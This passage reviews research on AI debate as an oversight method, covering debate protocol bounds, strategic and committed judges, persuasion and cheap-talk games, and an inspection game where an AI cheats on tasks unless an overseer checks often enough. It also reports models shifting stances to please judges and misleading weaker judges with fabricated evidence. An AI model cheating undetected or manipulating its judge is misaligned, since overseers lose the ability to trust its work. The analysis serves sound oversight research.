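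If the debate goes down d levels and ρ is the limit at each, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that minimum is 1 in 64, and about 290 repetitions reduce the risk of missing the lie to 1%. Splitting each claim into 99 subclaims over three levels produces nearly a million final subclaims, which would take much longer to check. Repetition works because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is conclusive.

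Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. If the claim is true and Alice has a suitable argument, she always wins by playing honestly. If the claim is false, Bob almost always wins by following his sampling recipe, given enough repetitions, and he doesn't need to know anything about Alice's strategy. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to tailor his strategy to the particular Alice he faces in order to succeed. Li and colleagues expect the dominant-strategy version to be easier and more stable to train. Their guarantee also holds for each individual question, rather than only on average over many questions.

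Penalising sensitivity is reasonable when every step relies on imprecise human judgment, since an argument that one misjudged paper could overturn isn't very convincing. It is less reasonable for mathematics, where a proof fails if any step fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. That would still exclude true claims about messy subjects if the debaters know only fragile arguments for those claims.

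### The limit of the black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. Imagine a checker who sees Alice's entire tree of subclaims, has an honest Bob's help and may put m questions to the oracle. Suppose that the sensitivity at every split is at least ρ and that the final questions are all different. The checker can then distinguish a true conclusion from some false one with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs

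m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

With ρ = 4, three levels and a 10% error rate, that means at least 52 questions.

The proof constructs a lie that the checker is unlikely to catch. If ρ is large, there are many sets of answers that would each change the conclusion if they were wrong. The checker's questions can't cover all of these sets well, so there is at least one it is unlikely to ask about. Changing the oracle's answers on only that set flips the conclusion, but the checker sees no difference unless it happens to ask one of those questions. This step relies on the oracle being a black box, so that its answers to other questions reveal nothing about the changed ones.

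Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound even though it asks a human only one question, because the bound counts Bob's questions to the oracle together with the judge's. Bob looks for the mistake by predicting human answers throughout the whole argument, so he does the work instead of the human. With qᵈ final subclaims, that can be far too much work even for a powerful system.

Li and colleagues conclude from the matching upper and lower bounds that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. Classical interactive proofs show how much can be gained by seeing inside a computation, but applying those methods here would require something like the program code of human judgment, which the researchers consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

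Chen, Kalai and Xi show that two special cases don't need a second debater. In the first, the conclusion survives errors in a fraction ε of the human answers, and a single prover can convince a verifier who asks a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer to get this robustness. It resembles the low sensitivity that Li and colleagues require, so their bound still applies. The second case does relax the black-box assumption, because the oracle follows a polynomial of low degree, a formula simple enough that its values at some points constrain its values elsewhere. One query is then enough against a prover with realistic computing power. They have databases in mind for this case, and see it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. No one has shown that human judgment has that kind of structure.

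## Debate when the judge is a player

All the results so far take the judge's rule as given. The judge becomes a player if we redraw the verdict as a decision node and give the judge a utility of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The debaters' payoffs stay the same. The judge still sees only the transcript, but now chooses how to interpret it, knowing the debaters' payoffs.

Write A and B for the debaters' strategies and J for the judge's rule. The profile (A, B, J) is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game if it meets two conditions:

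- Given J, neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone.
- Given A and B, no other rule would give the judge a higher chance of being right.

An analysis with a fixed judge requires only that neither debater can gain by changing strategy. Each possible judging rule produces its own zero-sum game between the debaters, with its own value. An equilibrium of the larger game, where the judge is also a player, is an equilibrium of one of these smaller games in which the judge also has no reason to change the rule. An analysis that fixes an arbitrary rule may therefore describe a debate in which no sensible judge would keep using that rule.

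The second condition has a simple form when a claim is either true or false. After reading a transcript m, the judge should pick whichever answer is more likely, using

P(true | m) = P(true) P(m | true) / [P(true) P(m | true) + P(false) P(m | false)]

The terms P(m | true) and P(m | false) are how often the debaters produce transcript m when the claim is true and when it is false, so they depend on A and B. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a certain argument comes up in 60% of debates about true claims and 20% of debates about false ones. A claim is then 75% likely to be true when the argument comes up. If debaters learn to use the argument as often for false claims as for true ones, that probability falls to 50%.

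The formula gives no answer for a transcript that the debaters never produce, because it divides zero by zero. Nash equilibrium allows the judge to respond to such a transcript in any way, however foolish. Several of the equilibria below exist only because of this freedom.

### Who needs to know whose rule

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduced a way to tell from a diagram which decisions depend on each other. A decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if the player making D has to know the decision rule at D′ to choose well. More exactly, D relies on D′ if some rule for D is optimal in one strategy profile but not in another that differs only at D′.

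Seeing what someone did is different from knowing the rule they followed. In one example, the first player sees a card and decides whether to bet. The second player sees the bet, but not the card, and then makes the same decision. What the bet tells the second player depends on the first player's rule, since a bet is worse news from someone who bets only on aces than from a habitual bluffer. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives a contrasting case in which two taxi drivers choose in turn which of two neighbouring hotels to wait outside. The second driver can see where the first one parked and doesn't need to know the rule behind that choice, but the first driver does need to predict what the second will do.

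Koller and Milch test whether D relies on D′ with a graphical criterion called s-reachability. They add a node with an arrow into D′ to represent the rule used at D′, hold fixed D and everything D's owner can see, and check whether the new node can still carry information about that owner's payoff. In a debate, the judge relies on the debaters' rules because, even after reading the arguments, learning how the debaters choose them would reveal more about the truth, which decides whether the verdict is correct. The debaters also rely on the judge's rule, since the verdict is their payoff.

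The loop would disappear if the judge could check the answer directly, because the debaters' habits would then be irrelevant. Treating the judge as a chance node also removes the loop, since the judge's behavior no longer depends on the debaters' strategies. The debaters' best strategies still depend on the judge's probabilities, which Hammond and colleagues call probabilistic relevance. The test can also identify a dependence that has no effect in a particular game, because it shows only that the dependence would matter for some choice of probabilities and payoffs on the same graph. In Li and colleagues' protocol, for instance, honesty is the best strategy against any opponent, so neither debater needs to know the other's decision rule, though both still need to know the verifier's.

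Language models adapt to the judge when they have the chance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) let models choose which of two stances to defend. In both debate and consultancy, models were substantially more likely to switch from their original stance when the prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with it.

A game without loops can be solved piece by piece, starting with a decision that relies on no others. Koller and Milch considered landowners along a new road who each decide what to build, based partly on their neighbours' plots. With four plots, the standard table of strategies would have about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. They split the problem into pairs of facing plots and solved a version with 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes. A debate with a strategic judge has no such starting point, so the judge's rule and the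 debaters' strategies have to be found together. More than one combination may solve the game, and some may leave the judge much less accurate than others.

### An adviser who can keep quiet

This problem arises in a small example with only one adviser and a judge. A claim is true with probability 0.6. Conclusive evidence about it exists with probability 0.8, whether the claim is true or false. The adviser sees any evidence that exists and can show or hide it, but cannot forge evidence or prove that none exists. The adviser wants the judge to approve the claim. The judge wants to approve true claims and reject false ones.

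| | Evidence exists | No evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Claim is false | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The first case is a fixed judge who believes any evidence and treats silence as uninformative. After silence, this judge still thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true and approves it. The adviser therefore hides all unfavourable evidence, so the judge approves every claim and is right 60% of the time.

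The rule would be sensible if the adviser always disclosed any evidence it had. Silence would then mean that no evidence existed, and the claim would be 0.12/0.20 = 60% likely. The judge would be right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.92. But the adviser has no reason to disclose evidence against the claim if the judge accepts the claim when the adviser is silent.

A strategic judge takes the hiding into account. When the adviser shows only favourable evidence, silence covers three cases: a true claim without evidence (0.12), a false claim without evidence (0.08) and a false claim whose evidence the adviser is hiding (0.32). The claim is then true with probability

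0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08 + 0.32) = 0.12/0.52 ≈ 0.23

so the judge rejects it. The adviser cannot improve on this, because showing favourable evidence wins approval and nothing helps without it. The judge approves the 48% of claims that come with proof and correctly rejects the 40% that are false, for an accuracy of 0.88. The 12% of claims that are true but unsupported lose out.

A chance node with the rule "reject silence" would also score 0.88. Modelling the judge as a player gives a reason to expect that rule, but an incomplete one, because the game has other equilibria.

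Suppose the judge approves the claim when the adviser is silent, and the adviser never shows any evidence, even when it is favourable. Silence then carries no information, so the claim remains 60% likely to be true and approval is the judge's best response. The adviser always gets approval, so it gains nothing by speaking. The judge's accuracy is back to 0.60. Approval remains a best response as long as the adviser hides at least seven-twelfths of the favourable evidence. Hiding seven-twelfths adds 0.28 to the probability that the claim is true and the adviser is silent, raising it to 0.40, the same as the probability that the claim is false and the adviser is silent. The game has infinitely many equilibria, but each gives the judge an accuracy of either 0.88 or 0.60.

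### Ruling out the bad equilibria

Game theorists use several refinements to narrow down Nash equilibria. One of them, subgame perfection, requires the players to be in equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved on its own. Vonk and colleagues illustrate it with a version of the deterrence game in which the adversary sees whether the threat is real. In one Nash equilibrium, the adversary plans to attack regardless, so the other side bluffs. Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium because the adversary would not attack if it saw that the threat was real.

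Hammond and colleagues extended this idea to multi-agent influence diagrams, where a subgame must include every node that matters to the decisions inside it. The adviser and the judge each need to know the other's rule, so the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection rules out no equilibria. A game tree does have a separate subgame after the adviser shows evidence, since the judge then knows everything. The result is still the same, because a judge who approves silence can satisfy subgame perfection by also approving proven claims.

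The 2021 paper also covers trembling-hand perfection, which requires that players stick to their strategies even if the others occasionally make mistakes. In its example, two governments decide whether to launch a cyberattack on each other. Peace is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by attacking first. But an undefended victim suffers badly, and any small chance that the other side attacks by accident makes attacking the better choice. Mutual attack is therefore the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

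To apply this to the adviser, suppose the judge intends to approve both silence and proof, but mistakenly rejects one silent case in 100 and one proven claim in 1,000. An adviser with favourable evidence gets approval 99% of the time by hiding it and 99.9% by showing it, so it shows the evidence. Once advisers show all favourable evidence, a claim met with silence is only 23% likely to be true. The judge should then reject silence, so the bad equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium. The one in which the judge rejects silence remains an equilibrium under the same mistakes.

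The conclusion depends on where the mistakes occur. Hammond and colleagues' definition accepts an equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria under some pattern of ever rarer mistakes. If the judge errs at least as often after proof as after silence, the adviser loses nothing by hiding favourable evidence, and approving silence remains an equilibrium. The standard definition therefore rules it out only if we add the assumption that the judge makes fewer mistakes after seeing proof. This assumption is natural because rejecting after proof is certainly wrong, whereas rejecting after silence in the bad equilibrium is wrong only 60% of the time.

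A different argument, which does not rely on mistakes, first eliminates every rule under which the judge rejects a proven claim or approves a disproven one, since no judge has a reason to do either. Against the remaining rules, the adviser never does worse by showing favourable evidence than by hiding it, and sometimes does better. The reverse holds for unfavourable evidence. The argument therefore also eliminates adviser strategies that hide favourable evidence or show unfavourable evidence. Silence then leaves the claim with a 23% probability of being true, and the judge rejects it.

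Both arguments assume players who reason about each other, so they are less convincing for an adviser that learns by trial and error. If the judge is approving everything, an adviser in training gets the maximum reward whether or not it shows its evidence, so it has no incentive to start showing it.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether a statement holds in every equilibrium of a game. In the adviser game, the judge is right more than 80% of the time in every equilibrium that survives the refinements, but not in every Nash equilibrium. A prediction about a strategic judge therefore has to specify which equilibria it covers.

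### Sceptical readers

Economists studied this kind of scepticism long before AI debate. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed what he called persuasion games, which he intended to apply to settings such as courtroom battles and regulatory decisions. In his main example, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product's quality. He may withhold them or report them vaguely but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. The buyer decides how many units to buy, and the salesman earns more when he sells more.

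This game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom calls it unnatural, since a real buyer would hardly ignore precise and reliable information. He therefore uses sequential equilibrium, which requires the buyer to form a belief consistent with each report, even an unexpected one, and to act on that belief. In every sequential equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

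The proof relies on the salesman always being able to report his data exactly. For any data, whatever he reports instead must therefore leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the data justify. But the buyer knows how the salesman behaves, so the buyer's estimates must be right on average. Since they are never too low, they can never be too high.

Suppose the quality is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. If every salesman stayed silent, the buyer would assume an average quality of 2, so a salesman with a product of quality 3 would speak up. The buyer would then assume an average of 1.5 for those who stayed silent, so a salesman with a product of quality 2 would speak up too. Only salesmen with products of quality 1 would remain silent, so the buyer assumes the lowest quality when a salesman says nothing. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism".

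He also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman presents the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a salesman with ten test scores shows a 9 and two 8s, the buyer concludes that the other seven are 8 or lower. The judge in feature debate, by contrast, would treat the three scores as a random sample.

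Milgrom's result is stronger than the one for the adviser game, where sceptical reading was only one of the possible outcomes, because the payoffs differ. His buyer purchases more as the estimate rises, so good evidence always earns the salesman something. An adviser who needs only a yes gains nothing from evidence if the judge would have said yes anyway. This suggests basing the adviser's reward on the judge's stated probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Showing favourable evidence would then raise the reward from 0.6 to 1, and the equilibrium in which everyone stays silent would disappear. Kenton and colleagues use a similar reward, although their frozen judge cannot become more sceptical.

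The other difference is that Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer does not know how much data the salesman has, but does not explore it. The adviser game is a simple version of that case, because one time in five the adviser has nothing to show. That probability determines how sceptical it is reasonable to be when the adviser shows nothing. The table assumes that the adviser shows favourable evidence and hides the rest.

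| Chance that evidence exists | Chance that the claim is true after silence | Best verdict after silence | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | Approve | 0.60 |
| 50% | 43% | Reject | 0.70 |
| 80% | 23% | Reject | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0% | Reject | 1.00 |

Below a threshold of one time in three for how often evidence exists, even a fully strategic judge approves every claim, and the adviser contributes nothing. To be sceptical to the right degree, a judge therefore needs to know how often evidence exists and what the adviser wants, and it may not know these things. A judge who wrongly believes the adviser is open will interpret silence exactly as the naive fixed judge did. Ordinary influence diagrams cannot generally represent players with different beliefs about which game they are in, or about each other's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete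 Information MAIDs*, address this limitation.

### When anyone can say anything

Scepticism works on the adviser because the evidence is verifiable, meaning that only someone whose claim is true can send it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two families. In one, which includes Milgrom's, people can withhold information but not lie. In the other, known as cheap talk, anyone can send any message without any direct penalty.

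*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of cheap talk. A sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that, in equilibrium, the sender effectively divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. Their theorem that such equilibria exist is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in its proof and supplied a corrected one.

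For example, a contractor knows what a repair should cost, and every figure between $0 and $1,000 is equally likely. The client wants to pay that amount, the contractor wants to receive $100 more, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. The contractor cannot credibly name the exact figure, because if the client believed it, the contractor would add $100. At best, the contractor can credibly say whether the cost is above or below $300. The client then pays the middle of the reported range, which is $650 or $150. If the cost is exactly $300, the contractor would like $400, which is halfway between these payments, and so is happy with either message. The contractor prefers to say "below" if the cost is lower and "above" if it is higher.

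How much the contractor can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. If the contractor wants only 0.02 extra, an equilibrium with five ranges is possible. If the contractor wants 0.25 extra or more, no message is informative. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they coordinate on the most informative equilibrium.

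There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can gain by changing alone, because the receiver would learn nothing by listening and the sender has no reason to inform a receiver who isn't listening. The unnatural equilibrium in Milgrom's sales game is of this type, but his refinement removes it because a precise, verifiable report has a meaning of its own. Cheap-talk messages have no such meaning. If the sender uses every message equally often whatever the truth, no message is a surprise, and small mistakes give the receiver no reason to start listening.

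If the adviser in the earlier example could forge evidence without effort or penalty, babbling would be the only possible result. The adviser wants approval whether or not the claim is true, so it would always send the message most likely to win approval. The judge would learn nothing and approve every claim, with an accuracy of 0.60.

### Does competition help in the worst case?

A debate has two senders with opposed interests, and one might hope that they would keep each other honest. Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone does not guarantee this. Their Proposition 2.4 concerns the risk they define for competitive debate, which pairs the judge's best rule with the worst equilibrium. Let R(X₀) be the lowest error rate the judge could achieve using only the prior information X₀, without a debate. The proposition says that

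risk of competitive debate = R(X₀)

so in the worst case the debate adds nothing.

The risk cannot be higher than R(X₀), because the judge can always ignore the transcript and get that error rate whatever the debaters do. It also cannot be lower. Whatever rule the judge uses, the debaters have a babbling equilibrium, in which their messages are unrelated to the truth, and no rule can do better than R(X₀) with such messages.

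The proof's appendix states without justification that optimal debaters would send uninformative messages. The main text explains that each debater cares only about the verdict, which depends only on X₀ and the messages. That reason is sufficient only if the same messages are available for true and false claims, so the argument fails when evidence is verifiable. Suppose the judge in the adviser game approves a claim only on seeing proof. An adviser with favourable evidence must then show it to win, so babbling is no longer an equilibrium. The judge's error rate is 0.12 in every remaining equilibrium, compared with 0.40 from prior information alone. If the game also included an opponent who wanted the claim rejected, that opponent would have a reason to produce the unfavourable evidence.

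The proposition is also explicitly about the worst equilibrium. Chen and colleagues point out that it is consistent with earlier experiments in which debate helped the judge, because those debaters may have reached a more informative equilibrium. With pure cheap talk, however, this explanation can apply only if neither debater knows the answer.

To see why, suppose that one debater, Alice, knows whether the claim is true. Whatever rule the judge follows, the available messages and their effects on the verdict are the same whether the claim is true or false, so the debaters play the same zero-sum game in both cases. Let v be Alice's probability of winning under optimal play. She can secure at least v in each case, while Bob can hold her average across the two cases to v. She therefore wins with probability v in both, so the verdict is unrelated to the truth in every equilibrium, including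 the best one.

The result changes if each debater has only part of the answer. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin, Bob sees another, and they debate whether the coins match. Alice wins if the judge says they do, and Bob wins otherwise. If both report truthfully, the judge is always right. Lying wouldn't help Alice, because Bob reports heads half the time whatever she has seen, so she wins half the time whatever she says. The same is true for Bob. Babbling is also an equilibrium, with an error rate of one half, so the focus on the worst case matters here. The honest equilibrium is also fragile, because if the coins landed heads 60% of the time, Alice would do better to report heads even after seeing tails.

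AI debate is mainly meant for systems that know more than the judge and often know the answer. If such debates inform the judge, the more likely explanation is that arguments are not pure cheap talk. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, model this by letting the true situation determine which arguments each debater can make. In one of their scenarios, a politician compares two economists by how many supporting examples each can find. Any single example proves little, but the economist who is right should be able to find more of them.

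Experiments with language models support this view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found the difference its title describes, which would not exist if models could argue equally well for anything. In the debates that helped human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters were told that winning was their primary objective and that they must not concede, so the improvement did not come from asking them to be fair.

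Those debaters had not been trained on the judge's verdicts, and such training might remove the advantage of arguing for the truth. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters on the verdicts. When they weakened the judge, a critique from Bob followed by a rebuttal from Alice nearly restored the accuracy that the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. The transcripts were evidently still informative after training, at least to a judge whose rule stayed the same.

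Chen and colleagues' own experiments had a much worse outcome. They asked pairs of models to find errors in answers written by GPT-4, with one model in each pair also acting as the judge. They measured performance by F2 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and puts more weight on catching errors than on avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone, but 24.9 when it judged a competitive debate between itself and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. In ten runs with Llama 3.1 as the other debater, GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 81.0 alone to 62.1 in debate.

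They also tested a collaborative version, asking the debaters to fill in missing evidence and admit when the other is right. Over ten runs with each of four pairs of models, it beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. Besides changing the goal, this version checks quotations word for word against the source, which makes some messages verifiable. Their theory also ranks collaborative debate at least as high as competitive debate, but the definitions are uneven because they measure competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and collaborative debate by its best.

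The proposition cannot account for the drop from 82.2 to 24.9. Under it, a judge who makes the best use of a debate does no worse than without one, because the judge can always ignore the transcript. F2 is not the error rate in the theorem, and a judge who merely becomes reluctant to report errors will lose many points on it. Even so, GPT-4o-mini would have scored far higher by keeping its own answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to judges who reason imperfectly and can be misled by overconfident claims and fabricated evidence. A model of a strategic judge assumes that this failure does not occur.

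## Judges who commit to a rule in advance

A judge who reasons badly during a debate, as GPT-4o-mini did, may do better by following a rule that someone worked out beforehand.

A committed judge needs two nodes in an influence diagram. The first is a decision node for the designer's choice of rule J, and the second is a chance node for the verdict, with probabilities set by J. Arrows run from the choice of J to the verdict, and also to the debaters' decisions because the debaters know the rule. The designer picks J before the debate to make the verdict accurate, taking into account how the debaters will respond, and no one on the judge's side makes any decisions after the debate begins. Kovařík and Carey point out that the designer and the judge may be different people, and that a designer can hard-code some rules and leave others for a human judge to apply.

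### An inspection game

Suppose an AI system can do a task honestly or cheat. If it cheats, it gains 1 if nobody notices and loses 4 if the overseer catches it. A check always exposes cheating but lowers the overseer's payoff by 1. A missed cheat lowers the overseer's payoff by 10, and catching the cheat prevents that loss. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer doesn't check |
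|---|---|---|
| AI cheats | −4, −1 | 1, −10 |
| AI is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the overseer is strategic, every equilibrium involves some cheating. An overseer who expects honesty has no reason to check, and without checks the AI would cheat. In the only equilibrium, both randomise. When the overseer checks with probability p, cheating earns the AI (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p on average, which is zero at p = 0.2. When the AI cheats with probability q, a check adds 10q to the overseer's expected payoff and subtracts 1, so the overseer is indifferent at q = 0.1. The AI therefore cheats undetected in 8% of tasks, and the overseer loses 1 per task on average.

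Harsher penalties don't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the AI lost 9 when caught instead of 4, it would still cheat on 10% of tasks, because its cheating rate q depends only on the overseer's payoffs. But the overseer would check only 10% of tasks, so undetected cheating would rise to 9% of all tasks.

If the overseer commits to checking 21% of tasks, cheating earns the AI 1 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.05, so the AI is always honest and the overseer's loss falls from 1 to 0.21 per task. Any committed rate above 20% keeps the AI honest, and a harsher penalty now lowers the rate the overseer needs.

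Deterrence benefits the overseer only because missed cheating hurts it. Suppose missed cheating did no harm and the 10 were a reward for each catch. The equilibrium probabilities would be the same, but the overseer would now prefer to commit to checking 19% of tasks. The AI would cheat every time, and the overseer would gain 0.19 × (10 − 1) = 1.71 per task on average. If a catch is always worth 10 more than a miss, deterring the AI leaves the overseer better off than the equilibrium only when each missed cheat lowers its payoff by more than 2. A judge whose reward depends on the number of errors found may therefore have a reason not to deter some errors.

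### Keeping to the rule

Once the AI is honest, the checks find nothing and the overseer would save 0.21 per task by dropping them. If the AI expects the overseer to drop them, it goes back to cheating. The promise to keep checking is credible if the overseer can't easily break it, for example because software draws the tasks at random and runs the checks automatically. A long relationship can also make the promise credible, if the overseer would lose more from future cheating after one skipped check than it saves by skipping it. Freezing a model judge's weights is a simple form of commitment, but a human judge with written instructions can still depart from them.

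The AI must also be able to learn the rule, either from an announcement or through training. Knowing the overall rate may not be enough, because an overseer could check exactly 21% of tasks but choose the short, easy ones, leaving the AI free to cheat on the long ones.

An overseer who commits to a rule must carry out the checks and also gives up the chance to react. If the overseer receives a tip about one task, they must still follow the random draw unless the rule covers tips. Similarly, a committed judge has promised to keep applying the rule even after discovering that debaters have found a flaw in it.

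### When commitment adds nothing

In the adviser game, where an adviser can show or hide evidence but cannot forge it, committing to the best rule guarantees the judge the accuracy of the better equilibrium, but no more. Suppose the judge commits to approving proven claims, rejecting disproven ones, and approving claims with probability b when the adviser is silent. Raising b makes the judge right more often about the 12% of claims that are true but lack evidence, and wrong more often about the 40% that are false. The judge's accuracy is 0.88 − 0.28b, so the best rule is to reject claims when the adviser is silent, which achieves 0.88. A strategic judge achieves the same accuracy in the better equilibrium, but committing rules out the other equilibrium, where accuracy is 0.60.

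Economists have proved this kind of result for several classes of game. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts, and the listener can check at most one. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) let the speaker choose from a set of statements that depends on the true situation, and ask which ones the listener should find persuasive. In both models, the listener either accepts or rejects the request, the speaker always wants it accepted, and the listener cares only about deciding correctly. The best rule the listener could commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when commitment is impossible.

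An example shows how the two can coincide. An applicant has two test scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and deserves to pass if they add up to at least 1. The examiner can check one score of the applicant's choice and passes anyone who shows a score of at least t. For t of ½ or more, the error rate is

(2t − 1)²/2 + (1 − t)²

The first term counts deserving applicants who fail, and the second counts undeserving ones who pass. The total is smallest at t = 2/3, where it is 1/6. Now suppose the examiner has made no promise and applicants show their higher score, x. The other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to x, so an applicant with x above ½ deserves to pass with probability (2x − 1)/x. This probability is ½ when x = 2/3, so the examiner would choose the same threshold after seeing the score.

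In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) prove a stronger result for rewards that can take any value. In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but not invent it. Without commitment, the dean pays 90 for good evidence and 50 for none, which is the average value of the professors who show nothing.

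The dean can't do better by announcing salaries in advance, because the best salaries to announce are the ones the dean would have paid anyway. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay them more than professors who show no evidence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less, so moving the two salaries closer together would bring at least one of them closer to the right amount.

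The general theorem has four main assumptions:

- Everyone with evidence can reveal all of it, and anyone who can imitate a second type can also imitate every type that the second can.
- The agent wants a higher reward whatever the evidence.
- Whatever the principal believes about the agent, there is a single best reward, and rewards further from it on either side are worse.
- An agent who is indifferent reveals the whole truth, and the principal takes an unexpected disclosure at face value.

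The last assumption, called truth-leaning, removes equilibria in which nobody discloses anything. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) calls it intuitive, but it is less obviously true of a trained debater, because a debater rewarded for winning has no incentive to prefer the whole truth when a partial truth wins equally often. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) gives another reason to expect the same outcome, showing that the outcome survives a test against coordinated deviations.

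Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to a defendant's right to remain silent. US law forbids a jury from holding silence against the defendant. The theorem implies that a jury concerned only with reaching the right outcome should not promise to follow such a rule. In the adviser game, a strategic judge who made the same promise would become the naive judge who approves every claim.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) obtained a similar result in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, allowing some agents to want the opposite of what others want. Each type's payoff from an action must be either u(a) or −u(a), for the same function u. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows that the result can fail without this condition. In the counterexample, a principal who wants to favour agents without evidence can refuse a request, grant it in part or grant it in full. Agents without evidence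 value partial approval exactly halfway between refusal and full approval, while agents with evidence value it slightly more.

With one set of numbers that fits the example, a principal who cannot commit does best by giving everyone partial approval, which yields 1.54. A principal who can commit can get 1.58 by giving partial approval to agents who show evidence and a lottery between full approval and refusal to the rest. Agents with evidence are willing to show it because they prefer the certainty of partial approval to the lottery. But once they have shown it, the principal would rather refuse them, so the scheme works only if the principal is committed to it in advance.

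Hancart also gives a general condition. Let V(α) be the principal's payoff from committing to rule α when the agent responds in its own interest and breaks ties in the principal's favour. If the agent has finitely many strategies and V has no jump at the best rule, some equilibrium without commitment is equally good. In the inspection game,

V(p) = 9p − 10 for p < 0.2, and V(p) = −p for p ≥ 0.2

so the payoff jumps from −8.2 to −0.2 at exactly the best checking rate. The jump disappears if a missed cheat costs the overseer 2, the same value at which deterrence stops paying.

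### Costly checks and unverifiable claims

The examiner's threshold also stops being an equilibrium if checking a score takes even a little effort. If only applicants with a score of at least 2/3 ask for a check, every check confirms what the examiner already expects. The examiner then saves effort by believing these applicants without checking, and all the other applicants start asking too. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can check only one fact, but checking it takes no effort. An overseer of AI systems usually has to spend time or computation on a check, so their result doesn't show that such an overseer can do without commitment.

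Cheap talk (messages the judge cannot verify) is useless if every agent simply wants a higher reward, whether or not the judge commits to a rule in advance. It can inform the judge only when agents with different information want different things, and commitment can then be valuable.

Hart and colleagues show this with two equally likely types of professor. The first has no evidence, is worth 60 and wants as high a salary as possible. The second has bad evidence, is worth 30 and wants a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwanted duties. Without commitment, the dean pays both 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, both salaries are equally far from 50, so the second professor is willing to reveal the evidence. The dean then pays the second professor exactly 30 and overpays the first by 10, instead of being off by 15 on both. The dean has to commit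 in advance because, once the first professor is known to be worth 60, the dean would rather pay 60 than 70. Hart and colleagues add that the example also works with pure cheap talk if the first professor's ideal salary is 80.

Commitment would also help the client in the repair example, where the contractor wants $100 more than the true cost. Without commitment, the client's root-mean-square error is $176 in the most informative equilibrium. Promising to pay whatever the contractor asks, up to $900, reduces it to $93. On most jobs the contractor asks for $100 too much, and the client can work out the true cost from the request but must still pay the full amount.

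### Rules for choosing a debate's winner

Heckett and Conitzer study a judge who commits to a rule before two opposed debaters argue. The judge publishes a rule M that gives each debater's probability of winning for every pair of arguments they could submit. The debaters then play a zero-sum game, using whatever arguments the true situation allows them. The judge wants a rule that makes the deserving side win as often as possible.

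In Heckett and Conitzer's example, two economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage helps productivity. The politician judging them recognises 200 historical periods, 40 of which contain a wage rise. Of those 40 cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has more. Each economist submits four cases, which the politician can verify are genuine. Both can easily find four, so the politician can't tell which side has more support just by seeing them.

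The solution is to let irrelevant details affect the decision. For example, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names, which the economist with more cases is more likely to satisfy. In the simplest general rule, the judge publishes a random ranking of all possible submissions, and the debater who submits the higher-ranked one wins. If each side submitted a single case, the undeserving side would win with probability 8/(8 + 32) = 20%. With four cases each, the sides have 70 and 35,960 possible submissions, and that probability falls to about 0.2%.

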